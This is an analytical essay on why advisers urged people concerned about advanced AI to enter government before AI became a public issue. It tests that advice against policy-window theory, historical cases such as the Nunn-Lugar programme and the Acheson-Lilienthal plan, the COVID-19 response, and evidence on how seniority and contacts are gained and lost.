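# Early AI Governance Careers as Preparation for Policy Windows

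## The argument for entering government before AI was a public issue

AI governance is the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence, and the work of improving them. It involves companies and international bodies as well as states. Between 2017 and 2022, when few politicians were interested in the subject, a small group of researchers, grantmakers and career advisers urged people who worried about advanced AI to take jobs in and around government. They expected politicians to become interested later. They thought officials would then have to make important decisions quickly, and that people who already had seniority, contacts and their colleagues' trust would have more influence than people who arrived later.

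The advice relied on two ideas, positioning and career capital. Positioning means taking roles and building standing now mainly for the influence they may give later. Career capital is the skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that make a person more effective later. For example, a junior analyst who spends five years on defence procurement may be positioning herself to influence AI policy, even if her job doesn't involve AI. Her career capital is her knowledge of how the Pentagon buys things and the colleagues who would vouch for her.

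Most of these advisers belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many were also longtermists, who hold that people should give heavy weight to how their choices affect the far future. On this view, AI stood out because systems far more capable than those of 2017 might cure diseases and multiply wealth, but might also cause a catastrophe through accidents, misuse, or companies or states skimping on safety as they raced each other. Much of the advice came from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit named for the rough number of hours in a career. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, employed several of the writers, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, had funded work on AI since about 2015.

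The field was tiny. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, guessed that a few thousand people worldwide would describe themselves as primarily longtermist. He based this on an estimate of about 6,500 active effective altruists and a 2019 survey in which 40% of respondents put the long-term future first. He compared the figure with the roughly 700,000 registered Libertarian voters in the United States. Fewer still had the interests and experience for governance work, and he had trouble finding enough good grants to make. In 80,000 Hours' *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (2017), Miles Brundage, a researcher at the Oxford institute, listed the places doing serious work on long-term AI policy. His nearly complete list had eight entries, three of them AI developers. Helen Toner and others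 added another in 2019 by founding the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.

Governments were already paying some attention to AI. The White House had published a report on its future in 2016, and China announced a national AI strategy in 2017. But officials mostly dealt with immediate issues: liability for driverless cars, drones, job losses and biased algorithms. Brundage estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy concerned the highly capable systems that developers might build later. In January 2019, Niel Bowerman, the specialist in AI policy careers at 80,000 Hours, attributed this neglect to governments' mandate to deal with pressing social problems, which leads them to invest less in speculative, distant ones. He wrote that he had seen little evidence that they were engaging with the long-term risks of AI. Giving Compass, a website for donors,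 reprinted that remark, but 80,000 Hours removed it when revising the article in 2023, by which time it was out of date. *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, also from 80,000 Hours, says widespread attention came in late 2022 and 2023, especially after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Acting without knowing what to propose

The advisers wanted people in government but could not say what those people should do there. Carrick Flynn addressed this problem in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017). He had spent more than a year recruiting for the Future of Humanity Institute and managed its AI strategy programme, though he wrote in a personal capacity.

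Flynn thought practical policy work was "mostly stalled" because the research it depended on was unfinished. The important questions (how an arms race might start, whether one developer or many would lead, how open research should be) were too tangled for most researchers to make progress on. He called untangling them "disentanglement research" and thought the talent for it was rare and hard to spot in advance. He expected that once a few people had untangled the questions, a larger number of ordinary researchers could answer them and recommendations would follow. Only then would a great deal of practical policy work open up. Until that happened, most of the talented people who wanted to help could not do so directly.

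Flynn was cautious about concrete proposals because he did not think anyone knew whether intellectual-property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, whether a government should build a national AI laboratory, or whether developers should face strict liability for accidents. Legislators find it difficult to reverse a law they have recently passed, and states can start an arms race far more easily than they can stop one, so an early mistake might be hard to undo. Ordinary political instincts also seemed a poor guide, since Flynn had heard weak but not absurd arguments that openness, antitrust enforcement and drawing wide attention to AI might each do harm. He firmly recommended only three things: funding safety research, adopting a principle that AI should serve the common good, and avoiding arms races. He tentatively added a fourth, paying for joint research projects between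 governments in politically neutral countries. Brundage, commenting on a draft, pointed out that even avoiding arms races could be done in many different ways.

Flynn's career advice followed from this diagnosis. If the research bottleneck cleared late and AI developed fast, many capable people might need to act at once, within a very short period. To be able to move on short notice, people were advised to study, collect credentials, keep in touch with one another and get into positions of influence, especially in the US federal government. The post is now labeled "No longer endorsed", so it is good evidence of what people heard in 2017 but not of what Flynn thinks today.

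The main objection came from a commenter on the post who claimed an inside view of Washington. He accepted the advice about career capital but questioned the waiting. He argued that some of the questions would never be settled, so a field that waited for high confidence might wait forever. Meanwhile other people, most of them less careful, would make proposals, gain a reputation for them, and have more influence in later rounds of policymaking. Washington think tanks were already hiring for AI programmes. Somebody would write policy either way, so if cautious people stayed silent, it would be less carefully considered. He added that early movers get to frame an issue, and that officials who first met AI as a safety problem might think differently from officials who first met it as a source of military advantage.

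Much of this disagreement is about whether early mistakes can be undone. Flynn thought that early policies set a direction that is hard to change later. The commenter thought that early mistakes do less harm because people can learn from them before the stakes rise, though he conceded that people may not know in advance which mistakes are reversible. Neither had evidence from AI policy, because very little of it existed yet.

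The other part of the disagreement, whether waiting would bring answers, did get a partial test. Flynn was waiting for what Muehlhauser called strategic clarity, which means understanding intermediate goals well enough to tell which ones to pursue. An intermediate goal is something short of "AI goes well" that a person could work towards, such as a licensing rule or a research budget. By 2021 Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing candidates with other veterans of the field, tried to produce clarifying research himself, and paid others to try. He reported very little consensus on which goals would do more good than harm, and possibly less than a few years before. The veterans could not agree on whether faster or slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe less likely.

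That is one funder's account, but he was well placed to know, and it fits poorly with Flynn's sequence. Four years later, the research had produced little direction, and it was no clearer when the mobilization would come. This doesn't show that the commenter was right to want early proposals, since people who could not agree on whether their proposals would help or harm might well have made bad ones.

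Another reader of Flynn's post suspected that the sequence was backwards. AI strategy depends on how governments and companies behave, and both are complicated. He knew the medical establishment from experience, and thought that if ten clever effective altruists theorized about it, somebody with years in the field could refute their theory in minutes. On this view, people should enter institutions to find out what is worth proposing. Perry and Uuk (2019), in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, made a related case for a new subfield that would study how policy gets made, alongside the existing work on what policies states should adopt. Muehlhauser came to a similar view, telling would-be strategists to work in a key government or a leading AI laboratory, ideally both, before trying to supply the missing strategic clarity.

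### What research leaves behind

Allan Dafoe gave a reason to prepare that does not depend on anyone finding the answers in advance. In a 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, he described how research supplies assets that later help a general, chief executive or head of state make an important decision well. These assets include technical solutions and strategic insights, but also a shared sense of the danger, competent advisers, and the credibility and connections that get those advisers a hearing.

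Dafoe contrasted two models of why research is worth funding. On what he called the product model, its value lies mainly in the specific questions it answers. He thought this model fitted work on a COVID-19 vaccine, where everyone knows what the vaccine should do. In AI governance, he attributed perhaps 80% of the value to other benefits, which he called the field-building model. Research projects draw in experts from other fields, teach the researchers things they never write down, give thoughtful people authority, and train junior people and help them find jobs.

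The 80% is Dafoe's personal estimate, with no calculation behind it, and he hedged it. He thought most researchers should still concentrate on producing good research because the other benefits are by-products of it, much as governments fund basic science on the merits of each project and get a trained workforce as a result. In a footnote, he allowed that findings become more valuable as a governance problem becomes clearer, more urgent and in need of a written solution, which is also when officials suddenly want advice. So the 80% describes the quiet years, and on Dafoe's account the written product's share of the value should rise just when researchers' credibility and contacts come into use. Even then, he expected the experts' unwritten knowledge to remain critical.

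His main example was the international control of advanced AI if military competition over it became dangerous. He predicted that any blueprint drawn up many years ahead would almost surely fail, because so much would depend on which governments were involved and what they feared. But he thought trying to write one was still worthwhile, citing Eisenhower's maxim that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". He said his own reading and conversations had taught him a great deal that he could not easily write down but could apply when a particular situation arose.

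Dafoe chose the atomic bomb as his historical parallel. H. G. Wells imagined atomic weapons in 1913 and helped physicists such as Leo Szilard foresee the arms race they might bring. But the attempt at international control in 1945 and 1946 depended on details nobody could have foreseen: Soviet espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe, the technicalities of processing uranium, and the temperaments of a few men. The most serious American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, needed the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, nearly blocked it, and Bernard Baruch, who presented the American position at the United Nations, altered it and argued for it poorly. Dafoe concluded that the world needs experts on hand across many subjects who are ready to adapt what they know and have trusted access to those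 with power "in the room".

The episode supports him on the value of such people, but it is less encouraging about what they can achieve. Oppenheimer and Bush had as much expertise and access as any adviser could hope for, and they got a good plan written, but international control did not happen.

### Which posts, and for which years

Where to work depended partly on how one expected AI to develop. Dafoe observed that someone who expects one developer to build a superintelligent system quickly has reason to focus on the developers most likely to do so. If AI spreads more like electricity did, changing armies, labour markets and trade, existing institutions will do much to shape it, and broad expertise inside them is more useful. He wanted the field to cover both possibilities.

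Bowerman made the case for working in the US government. His article, since retitled *Working in US AI policy* (80,000 Hours, 2019), drew on conversations with three senior US officials, three federal employees in science and technology, three congressional staffers and a number of outside advisers and laboratory scientists. In its 2019 summary, 80,000 Hours argued that the US government will probably be a key actor in how advanced AI develops. Competition could push developers into a race to the bottom on safety, which a government can either worsen or prevent. Good outcomes are therefore more likely if more thoughtful people in government understand AI and care about its long-term effects. Bowerman saw room for hundreds of people to build expertise in roles that "may one day allow them" to work on the parts of policy that mattered most. The 2023 revision drops "one day". It also advises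 that, with interest in AI rising, it may be better to build career capital in AI or emerging technology itself, whereas spending some years on unrelated defence work had once looked nearly as good.

The revised article argues at greater length that elected politicians are generalists who rely on specialists inside government both to shape their priorities and to carry them out. It adds that the state has instruments no company has, including taxation, antitrust law and the power to make firms put government contracts first. Most of the mid-level and senior officials 80,000 Hours interviewed could describe having had a large positive effect, though more often by stopping a harmful policy than by creating a helpful one. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it had not been able to vet these stories, and people who agree to talk about their careers are not a random sample of the civil service. The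 interviews do show that these insiders believed an individual could make a difference.

Bowerman's other main reason was that the career would still be valuable if AI never came up. An official with influence could work on biological risks or the prevention of war between great powers, or could leave for a good job elsewhere. The position therefore had option value, since its holder did not need to know in advance which of these paths would be most useful. Flynn's version has much less option value, since his positions were meant to carry out a strategy that others would supply.

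80,000 Hours expected the typical person on this path to have little social impact, but recommended it because the rare successes could be very large. To have a large effect, a person must be in the right place at the right time and see what to do. AI must also carry large stakes, and the coordination problems between states and companies must be solvable, but not so easily that they would be solved without much effort. Finally, there must be critical junctures, moments when a choice fixes the path for a long time. The article thought it unlikely that all of these conditions would hold. It also said that a policy job at a leading AI company was generally a better place to start than an equally senior one in Washington, so its case for government applies mostly to a later stage of a career.

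Muehlhauser called that later stage "AI crunch time", a period of one to 20 years in which people make the decisions that matter most for the outcome of advanced AI. He guessed that if it came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. He also guessed that many of the decisions would fall to technology and national security policymakers in the United States, China and a few other countries, to technology firms with very large computing resources, and perhaps to a few semiconductor companies. He declined to defend these guesses and warned that many of the most important decisions might come earlier. On his dates, someone aged 25 in 2021 would be anywhere from 29 to 64 when crunch time began, so the estimate was little help in deciding when to be ready.

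Muehlhauser's advice for living with that uncertainty was to build credibility, "both deserved and perceived", over many years of dedicated service, while continuing to think about what would help in different futures. Flynn thought the lack of clarity was holding everybody up, but Muehlhauser saw it as a reason to build seniority, which would be useful whichever goal turned out to be right. A drawback he did not dwell on is that someone who took his advice might reach the decisive moment with rank and a good name but no particular idea of what to ask for. Someone who had followed Flynn would expect somebody else to hand over a strategy at that point, while a follower of Dafoe would have thought through many possible plans and discarded most of them.

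### The argument as a chain

80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* has since restated the case more briefly, saying that policy windows can open and close quickly and that "being inside government positions you to act when they do". The organization's later guide, *The US AI policy landscape* (2025), still acknowledges that nobody can predict precisely when and where the key decisions will be made. The four writers were recommending a bet that several things would happen in turn.

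1. A policy window opens: for a limited period decision-makers attend to AI and could adopt something that they would not have adopted before or after. It may not open during a given person's career. It may also open over jobs or exports when she has prepared for catastrophic risk.
2. She holds a relevant position when it opens. Responsibility for AI may have gone to a different department, or she may have left government the year before. Bowerman's remedy was to become somebody whose opinion people seek out wherever the decision ends up.
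3. The people making the decision trust her. Muehlhauser's phrase about deserved and perceived credibility matters here, because a competent person whom colleagues suspect of serving an outside cause has only the deserved half.
4. She has something to propose, in a form that an official can use within weeks. On this link the advice was thinnest, for the reasons Flynn gave.
5. She presses it. This costs some of the standing that she spent years building, and a decade of not making enemies may be poor training for it. Blocking a bad proposal counts too, and if Bowerman's interviewees are typical it may be the commoner kind of success.
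6. The result lasts beyond the next election or the next change of mood.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so the chance that all six hold is the product of their conditional probabilities. If each step had a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones had, all six would hold about 12% of the time (0.7^6). The 70% is illustrative; nobody in these years estimated the steps individually. The advisers argued that the stakes were large enough to justify the long odds, but that works only if no step's probability is close to zero. One person does not need to complete every step. An outside researcher can write a proposal and an insider can promote it within government, which improves the odds if the two know and trust each other.

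Flynn assumed that AI policies would be hard to reverse, which was a large part of why he wanted people to wait. The same assumption also justifies spending ten years preparing for a policy window. If a new administration can quickly cancel policies that took years of positioning to win, then acting too early is less dangerous than Flynn feared, and being in position when a window opens is less valuable than all four of them hoped.

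## How policy windows open and close

John Kingdon, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, introduced the idea of a policy window in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He wanted to know why the US government takes up some issues and ignores others that look just as serious. He drew on 23 case studies and 247 interviews about health and transport, conducted in the late 1970s with people in and around the federal government.

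Kingdon thought that noticing problems, developing options and choosing between them happen separately and in any order, rather than in the textbook sequence. He described three "streams" that run side by side most of the time. In the problem stream, officials learn about problems from statistics, feedback on existing programmes or disasters, and they have time to take only a few seriously. In the policy stream, specialists such as congressional staff, budget officials and academics develop proposals by circulating papers, testifying at hearings, talking over lunch and revising. The proposals that survive look technically workable, fit the specialists' values, cost a tolerable amount and stand some chance with elected politicians. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration, pressure from interest groups and the "national mood", meaning politicians' sense of what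 the public wants.

A policy window opens when officials are worried about a problem, somebody has a workable answer, and the politics favour acting. Usually someone has to connect the three, and Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. They invest time and reputation in a proposal and look for a problem to attach it to. In his words, they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that policy entrepreneurs need a solution ready because attention often moves on before anyone can design a policy from scratch. They also infer from the model that attention may rise and stay high only once officials know that a solution exists. If so, Flynn's plan of waiting for research had a drawback he didn't consider, because a field without proposals may get fewer windows as well as missing the ones it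 gets.

Kingdon mainly explained how issues reach the agenda, and many issues that reach it never become law. Signé's *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (2026) reviews later scholars' attempts to explain adoption. Herweg and colleagues (2015) split Kingdon's window into an agenda window, in which entrepreneurs join a problem to a proposal, and a decision window, in which they have to get the proposal past vetoes and win enough party support. Another group found that many people take part while an issue is reaching the agenda, but that participation narrows to those with formal authority when the decision is made. An outside expert can therefore help a great deal early on and then have no part in the decision.

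On Kingdon's account, most policy windows close before anyone uses them. The Commons Library, a resource site for campaigners, summarizes his reasons: officials believe they have dealt with the problem, people conclude that nothing will happen, the crisis passes, a key official leaves, or no single alternative emerges. The last reason should have worried people working in AI governance in 2021, because the field's veterans could not agree on which goals would do more good than harm.

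### Scheduled and unscheduled windows

Some policy windows open on a schedule, with elections, budgets and the renewal of laws that have an expiry date. Others open because of unexpected events, such as a plane crash or a surprise election result. Kingdon thought scheduled windows mattered more than people assume, and Howlett (1998) tested this in Canada in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*.

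Howlett sorted windows into four kinds. A routine window opens on schedule. A discretionary window opens when a politician decides to take up an issue, usually one already of some public concern. A spillover window opens when attention to one issue spreads to a related one. A random window opens after an accident or crisis. He counted how often members of Canada's Parliament mentioned six issues between 1977 and 1992: acid rain, nuclear power, Native affairs, the constitution, drug abuse and capital punishment. He compared the counts with newspaper coverage, crime and unemployment rates, elections, budgets, conferences of first ministers, and the throne speeches that open each session.

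Mentions of all six issues rose and fell in fairly regular cycles, rather than looking like the noise expected if random events drove attention. Acid rain, for instance, had a yearly and a half-yearly cycle. Mentions of all six correlated with throne speeches, and mentions of five correlated with budgets. Native affairs and the constitution rose together, with a correlation of 0.52, which suggests spillover between them. Newspaper coverage clearly led mentions in Parliament only on capital punishment. Howlett concluded that routine windows are the most common, discretionary ones infrequent, and random ones rare.

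I would trust the ordering less than the finding that routine windows exist.

The correlations with throne speeches are weak, between 0.12 and 0.22, and the study covers six issues in one country. It also counts mentions, and members of Parliament talk more about everything when a session opens. The test for random windows looks for regular cycles, but a series can have a regular cycle and still jump after an accident. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl happened during the period Howlett studied, and the cycles in nuclear mentions cannot show whether either accident opened a window.

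Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 applications of Kingdon's model published between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries. But Cairney and Jones (2016) found in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* that most empirical applications engage only superficially with wider policy theory, so the model's popularity is poor evidence that it is right.

### Disasters and long quiet periods

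Kingdon wrote that a disaster can bowl over everything else on the agenda. Thomas Birkland, who studied such focusing events systematically, found that their effect is more conditional. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible harm to a definable place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. He calls these events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract. The release of ChatGPT fits the definition only in part, since it was sudden and public but harmed no definable group at the time.

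Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* and found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. They can also lead interest groups to mobilize, some to widen the issue and others to contain it. Whether a window follows depends on conditions before the event, including whether organized groups were ready to act. *During Disaster* (DeLeo et al., 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, cites research showing that a single event tends not to open a window, and that windows open as experience of a problem accumulates. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings get enormous attention but seldom change policy, partly because each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem.

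In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why most policy hardly changes for decades. They attributed this to policy monopolies, in which a settled group of people controls both how everyone defines an issue and which institutions handle it. Change comes in bursts, when outsiders get into those institutions or take the issue to different ones. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, after the theory in evolutionary biology.

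All of this work is open to the criticism that scholars usually identify a window after a policy has changed, then explain the change by saying that a window was open. That explanation is nearly circular and can't be proved wrong. Signé lists the difficulty of testing among the main complaints against Kingdon's model, and notes that Cairney and Zahariadis responded with measurable indicators for each stream, such as sudden changes in social statistics or the strength of organized opposition. Birkland's "potential" event also helps with testing, because researchers can count the events that led to no policy change. Somebody planning a career in 2019 had neither these indicators nor a count of such events for AI.

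### What people had ready in four cases

President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September. The Justice Department had given Congress its draft within about a week, and much of the content predated the attacks. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the Clinton administration had asked for wider use of "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one telephone to another, but Congress left them out of the antiterrorism law it passed in 1996. The 2001 act extended them to foreign-intelligence investigations. Its title on money laundering drew on a bill introduced in August 2001 by Senator Carl Levin, who had been investigating banks since 1999.

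Viet Dinh, the law professor who led the drafting, was in the right position without having spent years building up to it, since he had joined the department only a few months before the attacks. The drafters could move quickly because they had a stock of proposals that Congress had already turned down. The window also narrowed, as the scholars of decision-making would expect. The House Judiciary Committee approved a more restrained bill by 36 votes to 0, but the House leadership replaced it with a text closer to the administration's. However, Congress set many of the surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, which turned a crisis window into a scheduled one. When that date came, Congress extended them briefly, then made most of them permanent in March 2006.

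The meat inspection law of 1906 began with Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which described the Chicago stockyards and came out as a book in February of that year. Sinclair, a socialist, wanted readers to care about the workers, but they cared about the meat. President Theodore Roosevelt sent two investigators to Chicago, Senator Albert Beveridge wrote an inspection bill, and the Senate attached it to the routine annual agricultural spending bill. When the packers' allies in the House resisted, Roosevelt released part of his investigators' findings. He signed the law on 30 June, about four months after the book appeared.

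Beveridge could build on existing inspections, because the Department of Agriculture had inspected some meat since the early 1890s. The preparation is clearer in the Pure Food and Drug Act, which Roosevelt signed on the same day. Harvey Wiley, the department's chief chemist since the early 1880s, had campaigned for such a law for years and had tested preservatives on volunteers, whom newspapers called the "Poison Squad". The Senate had already passed a food bill in February, and the House followed in June amid the anger over meat. This looks like a spillover window. Of the people in these cases, Wiley is the closest to the official the AI advisers had in mind, and he waited more than 20 years. The packers were also prepared, and their allies made the public pay for inspection and removed a requirement to date the cans.

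In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, the people with the proposal for securing the nuclear weapons spread over its republics were outside government. At Harvard, Ashton Carter, a physicist who had worked in the Pentagon, and three colleagues wrote *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study of who would control the arsenal. The Carnegie Corporation, a foundation that had funded work on avoiding nuclear war since the early 1980s, supported the research. A broader plan to spend $1 billion of the defence budget on aid to the Soviet Union had just collapsed in Congress. On 19 November, Carter and several others, including Carnegie's president, met Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Two days later the senators brought a group of colleagues to breakfast to hear Carter's findings, and then proposed a narrower plan to help secure and destroy the weapons. The Senate passed it by 86 votes to 8, and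 President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December.

The programme allowed up to $400 million in its first year and ran in Russia for more than two decades. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up the warheads on their territory. The researchers had the analysis, which the foundation had paid for before anybody knew the Soviet Union would collapse, and two senators with authority on defence supplied the trust and the votes. Carter had already influenced the programme when he joined the Pentagon in 1993 and began overseeing it.

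The Acheson–Lilienthal plan for international control of atomic energy, Dafoe's main analogy, had better preparation than any of these and failed. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science, had urged international control on the Secretary of War in September 1944, almost a year before Hiroshima. When the State Department set up a committee in January 1946, its consultants needed only about two months to produce a plan under which an international authority would own the dangerous parts of the industry, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. The problem had wide attention and a detailed solution existed, but the plan needed political support in Moscow as well as Washington. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, and it abstained when the UN commission approved the American version, by ten votes to none, on 30 December 1946. Kingdon's model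 is based on a single government, so it offers little guidance on windows that depend on two hostile ones. Congress used the domestic window with the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, which put the American programme under civilian control and sharply restricted the sharing of nuclear information, even with allies.

In each case somebody had done relevant work before the window opened, which supports Kingdon and Dafoe. The cases give less support to positioning, because Wiley, Carter and the physicists were working on the problem itself and would have been useful even if no window had opened. These are also famous cases, and three of them ended in a law. Such histories leave out people who had a good draft and waited 20 years for a window that never opened, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often preparation succeeds.

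### COVID-19 as a rehearsal

The pandemic let people in the effective altruism community try out the argument before AI became a public issue. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, left his work on AI for a year to work on the pandemic. *Hinges and crises* (Kulveit and the forum user technicalities, 2022), one of a series of forum posts, argues that crises make previously unthinkable policies possible, such as the pandemic's border closures, long stay-at-home orders and unconditional payments to much of the population. Kulveit and technicalities add that many other openings went unused, and that using one may depend on already having a proposal, a team of experts able to advise, and a network, all of which people can prepare in advance.

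They sorted projects by how long it takes to observe a situation, decide and act, and criticized their own community for concentrating on projects that take years or decades, such as books, basic research and community building. Longtermists' skills for acting within months, weeks or days were relatively undeveloped, so they proposed a standing emergency team. The seniority and credentials that the career advice emphasized also take years to build, and don't by themselves teach anyone to write a usable memo within days.

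Kulveit reports that he and his collaborators advised several governments, sometimes at executive level, and he was fairly confident that they had improved at least one country's policy during at least one wave. They were researchers who had not spent years rising in a health ministry. This is some evidence that quick, competent outsiders can influence policy, but it rests on his own account, and we can't know what those governments would have done without the advice.

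Other episodes from 2020 suggest that earlier work mattered. The RECOVERY trial in Britain enrolled its first patient nine days after its organizers drafted the protocol, and by June it had shown that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, reduced deaths among the sickest patients. Its leaders, Peter Horby and Martin Landray, were experienced in epidemic research and large trials, and the National Health Service gave them hospitals to work in. In the United States, volunteers received the first doses of Moderna's vaccine 66 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Government scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses and had already worked with the company. By contrast, 1Day Sooner, a group formed in 2020 to press for trials that deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, had a proposal and moved fast but had no standing with regulators. The first study to deliberately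 infect volunteers with the COVID-19 virus began in Britain in 2021, after several vaccines were in use. It exposed healthy, unvaccinated young adults to the virus to find a suitable infecting dose, not to test a vaccine.

Reacting fast mattered, but the people who did so most effectively had usually worked on something very close to the problem. General preparedness was a much weaker predictor of an effective response. The Global Health Security Index, a comparison of 195 countries published in October 2019, ranked the United States first.

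The pandemic is an imperfect model for AI. DeLeo and colleagues examined attention to infectious diseases in Congress and the *New York Times* from 1995 to 2020. They concluded that COVID-19 had a profound effect on both agendas but was not a classic focusing event, because experts had expected a pandemic, it had no single location, and it went on for a long time. When they wrote, governments had not yet learned much from it that they could apply to similar hazards. Kulveit and his co-author thought the pandemic's lessons would carry over to AI only if an AI crisis lasted weeks or years, governments had some role, the danger was partly visible and the public was engaged. Donald Hobson, a commenter, doubted that these conditions would hold. He described a laboratory whose system becomes far more capable than people without anyone outside noticing, so that everything is over before officials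 hear of it. That would leave no policy window to prepare for. Kulveit replied that he gave this scenario less weight than some other people do, and listed alternatives, including one in which a narrow AI system built for hacking causes a major disaster and the world reacts.

### Choosing a job without knowing the date

Scheduled windows are the most useful part of the model for someone deciding where to work. Election dates are known in advance, and Congress passes a defence authorization bill every year, to which members attach provisions on many subjects. If Howlett's ranking holds outside Canada, a modest job near an annual bill may bring more chances to act than a more prestigious one taken in expectation of a crisis.

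The timing of crisis windows can't be anticipated in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that a crisis window on catastrophic risks from AI has a 5% chance of opening each year. Somebody who stays in the same post for four years would then have about a 19% chance of being there when one opens, and somebody who waits 20 years would still have about a 36% chance of never seeing one.

Which office will matter is as hard to predict as when a policy window will open. Sinclair wrote about labour, but the Department of Agriculture got the new powers. Schiff (2024), cited by Signé, found that public attention on social media preceded congressional attention when people discussed AI's economic effects but not when they discussed its ethics. That suggests a window could well open over jobs or competitiveness, in committees where few people worried about catastrophe have gone to work. Other policy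 entrepreneurs will be waiting too, although Signé also cites Khanal and colleagues (2025), who argue that large technology companies can influence problems, proposals and politics at once, without needing to wait for a window.

Baumgartner and Jones's work also implies that if big changes come when new people break into a policy monopoly, the officials with the most seniority under the old arrangement may be the ones who lose control of the issue. Someone could spend a career rising in the office that handles AI today and then see the decision move out of that office. Expertise and contacts are easier to take elsewhere than rank. Carter was at a university in November 1991, and he could act because two senators were willing to listen to him.

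## What seniority, networks and trust make possible, and how they are lost

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ashton Carter had contacts and credibility, but the senators who listened to him had the rank. Rank, contacts and trust help in different ways when officials make a decision, and people lose them in different ways, but the career advice of 2017 to 2022 mostly grouped them together as career capital.

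### What a post allows

Political appointees are officials chosen by a president, vice president or agency head to serve in an administration. 80,000 Hours counts about 4,000 of them. Within the powers Congress has given their agency, they set its priorities, decide which rules to start or abandon, and approve the finished rules. For example, the appointee who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls on advanced chips, can start the process of tightening or loosening those controls.

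Just below the appointees is the Senior Executive Service (SES), the top tier of career officials, created by Congress in 1978. Appointees may fill up to a tenth of its roughly 7,000 posts. The career members have mostly worked their way up inside an agency, and they normally stay when the president changes. They run programmes, turn an appointee's aim into a budget request or the text of a rule, and write the options the appointee chooses from. They can rarely commit an agency to something its appointees oppose, but they can point out early that a proposal is unlawful or won't work. This fits what 80,000 Hours' interviewees said about stopping bad policies more often than starting good ones.

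Committee staff in Congress have no formal decision-making power, but they do much of the drafting. A member's personal staff divide their time between constituents, scheduling and a long list of subjects, while committee staff specialize in their committee's subjects and, according to 80,000 Hours, are more deeply involved in writing legislation. Political Science Now's *The Evolving Revolving Door Between Congress and the Lobbying Industry* reports that members have delegated more policymaking to staff as workloads grew and staff numbers fell. *Exit Strategy*, a study of congressional staff careers, finds that members who employed future lobbyists had higher legislative productivity, especially during those employees' final terms. That suggests individual staff matter, although able staff may also seek out productive members.

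80,000 Hours also tried to put a dollar figure on seniority by dividing the discretionary federal budget among the people at each level. It got $700,000 a year for the average federal employee, $142 million per person for SES members and appointees combined, and $425 million per person for appointees alone. The article gives the budget as $1.2 trillion, but its results fit a total of about $1.7 trillion. With $1.2 trillion, the two senior figures would be $100 million and $300 million. Either way, the method counts the same dollar at every level of the hierarchy, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, and everyone is constrained by their superiors. The figures are best read as showing how steeply influence rises with rank, not how much influence a particular person has, since a committee staffer who changes one clause of a bill may control no budget.

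Seniority is useful only in an institution that helps make the decision. A senior executive at the Department of Agriculture has the same rank as one at Commerce but no part in chip export controls. An institution's name can also be a poor guide to its role in AI policy. One House Judiciary subcommittee has "Artificial Intelligence" in its name, but 80,000 Hours describes its AI work as mostly about copyright and patents. The appropriations committees sound unrelated to AI but control funding for AI research and for the agencies that would enforce any rule. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' budgets and regulations for the president, has done much to shape how the executive branch buys and uses AI.

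People usually gain rank slowly. 80,000 Hours advises against entry-level jobs in the executive branch because promotion from them is hard. It suggests entering higher up with a law or master's degree, or rising through a think tank or university and then taking an appointment. Few people get that far. Rank is also the asset that others can take away most abruptly. Appointees normally leave with their president. A new agency head must wait 120 days before reassigning a career executive against her will, but can then move her to an office that has nothing to do with AI, where she keeps her grade but loses her influence. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to make career officials in policy-influencing posts easier to dismiss, which weakened job security, one of the main reasons for preferring such posts.

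### What clients pay for a lobbyist's contacts

There is no public data on what a civil servant's contacts are worth, but US lobbying firms have to report what each client pays them and which lobbyists worked on the account. Many lobbyists used to work for members of Congress, so economists can measure how their business changes when they lose a contact in Congress.

Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator brought in 24% less revenue once that senator left office. In the 2011 manuscript, they compared each lobbyist's half-yearly revenue from 1998 to 2008, before and after the old boss left, with that of lobbyists whose bosses stayed, within the same party and chamber. Because each lobbyist is compared with himself, talent and experience can't explain the drop. Revenue did not decline before the senator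 left, fell in the first half-year afterward, and was still 20% lower three years later. The median former staffer lost about $182,000 a year in revenue.

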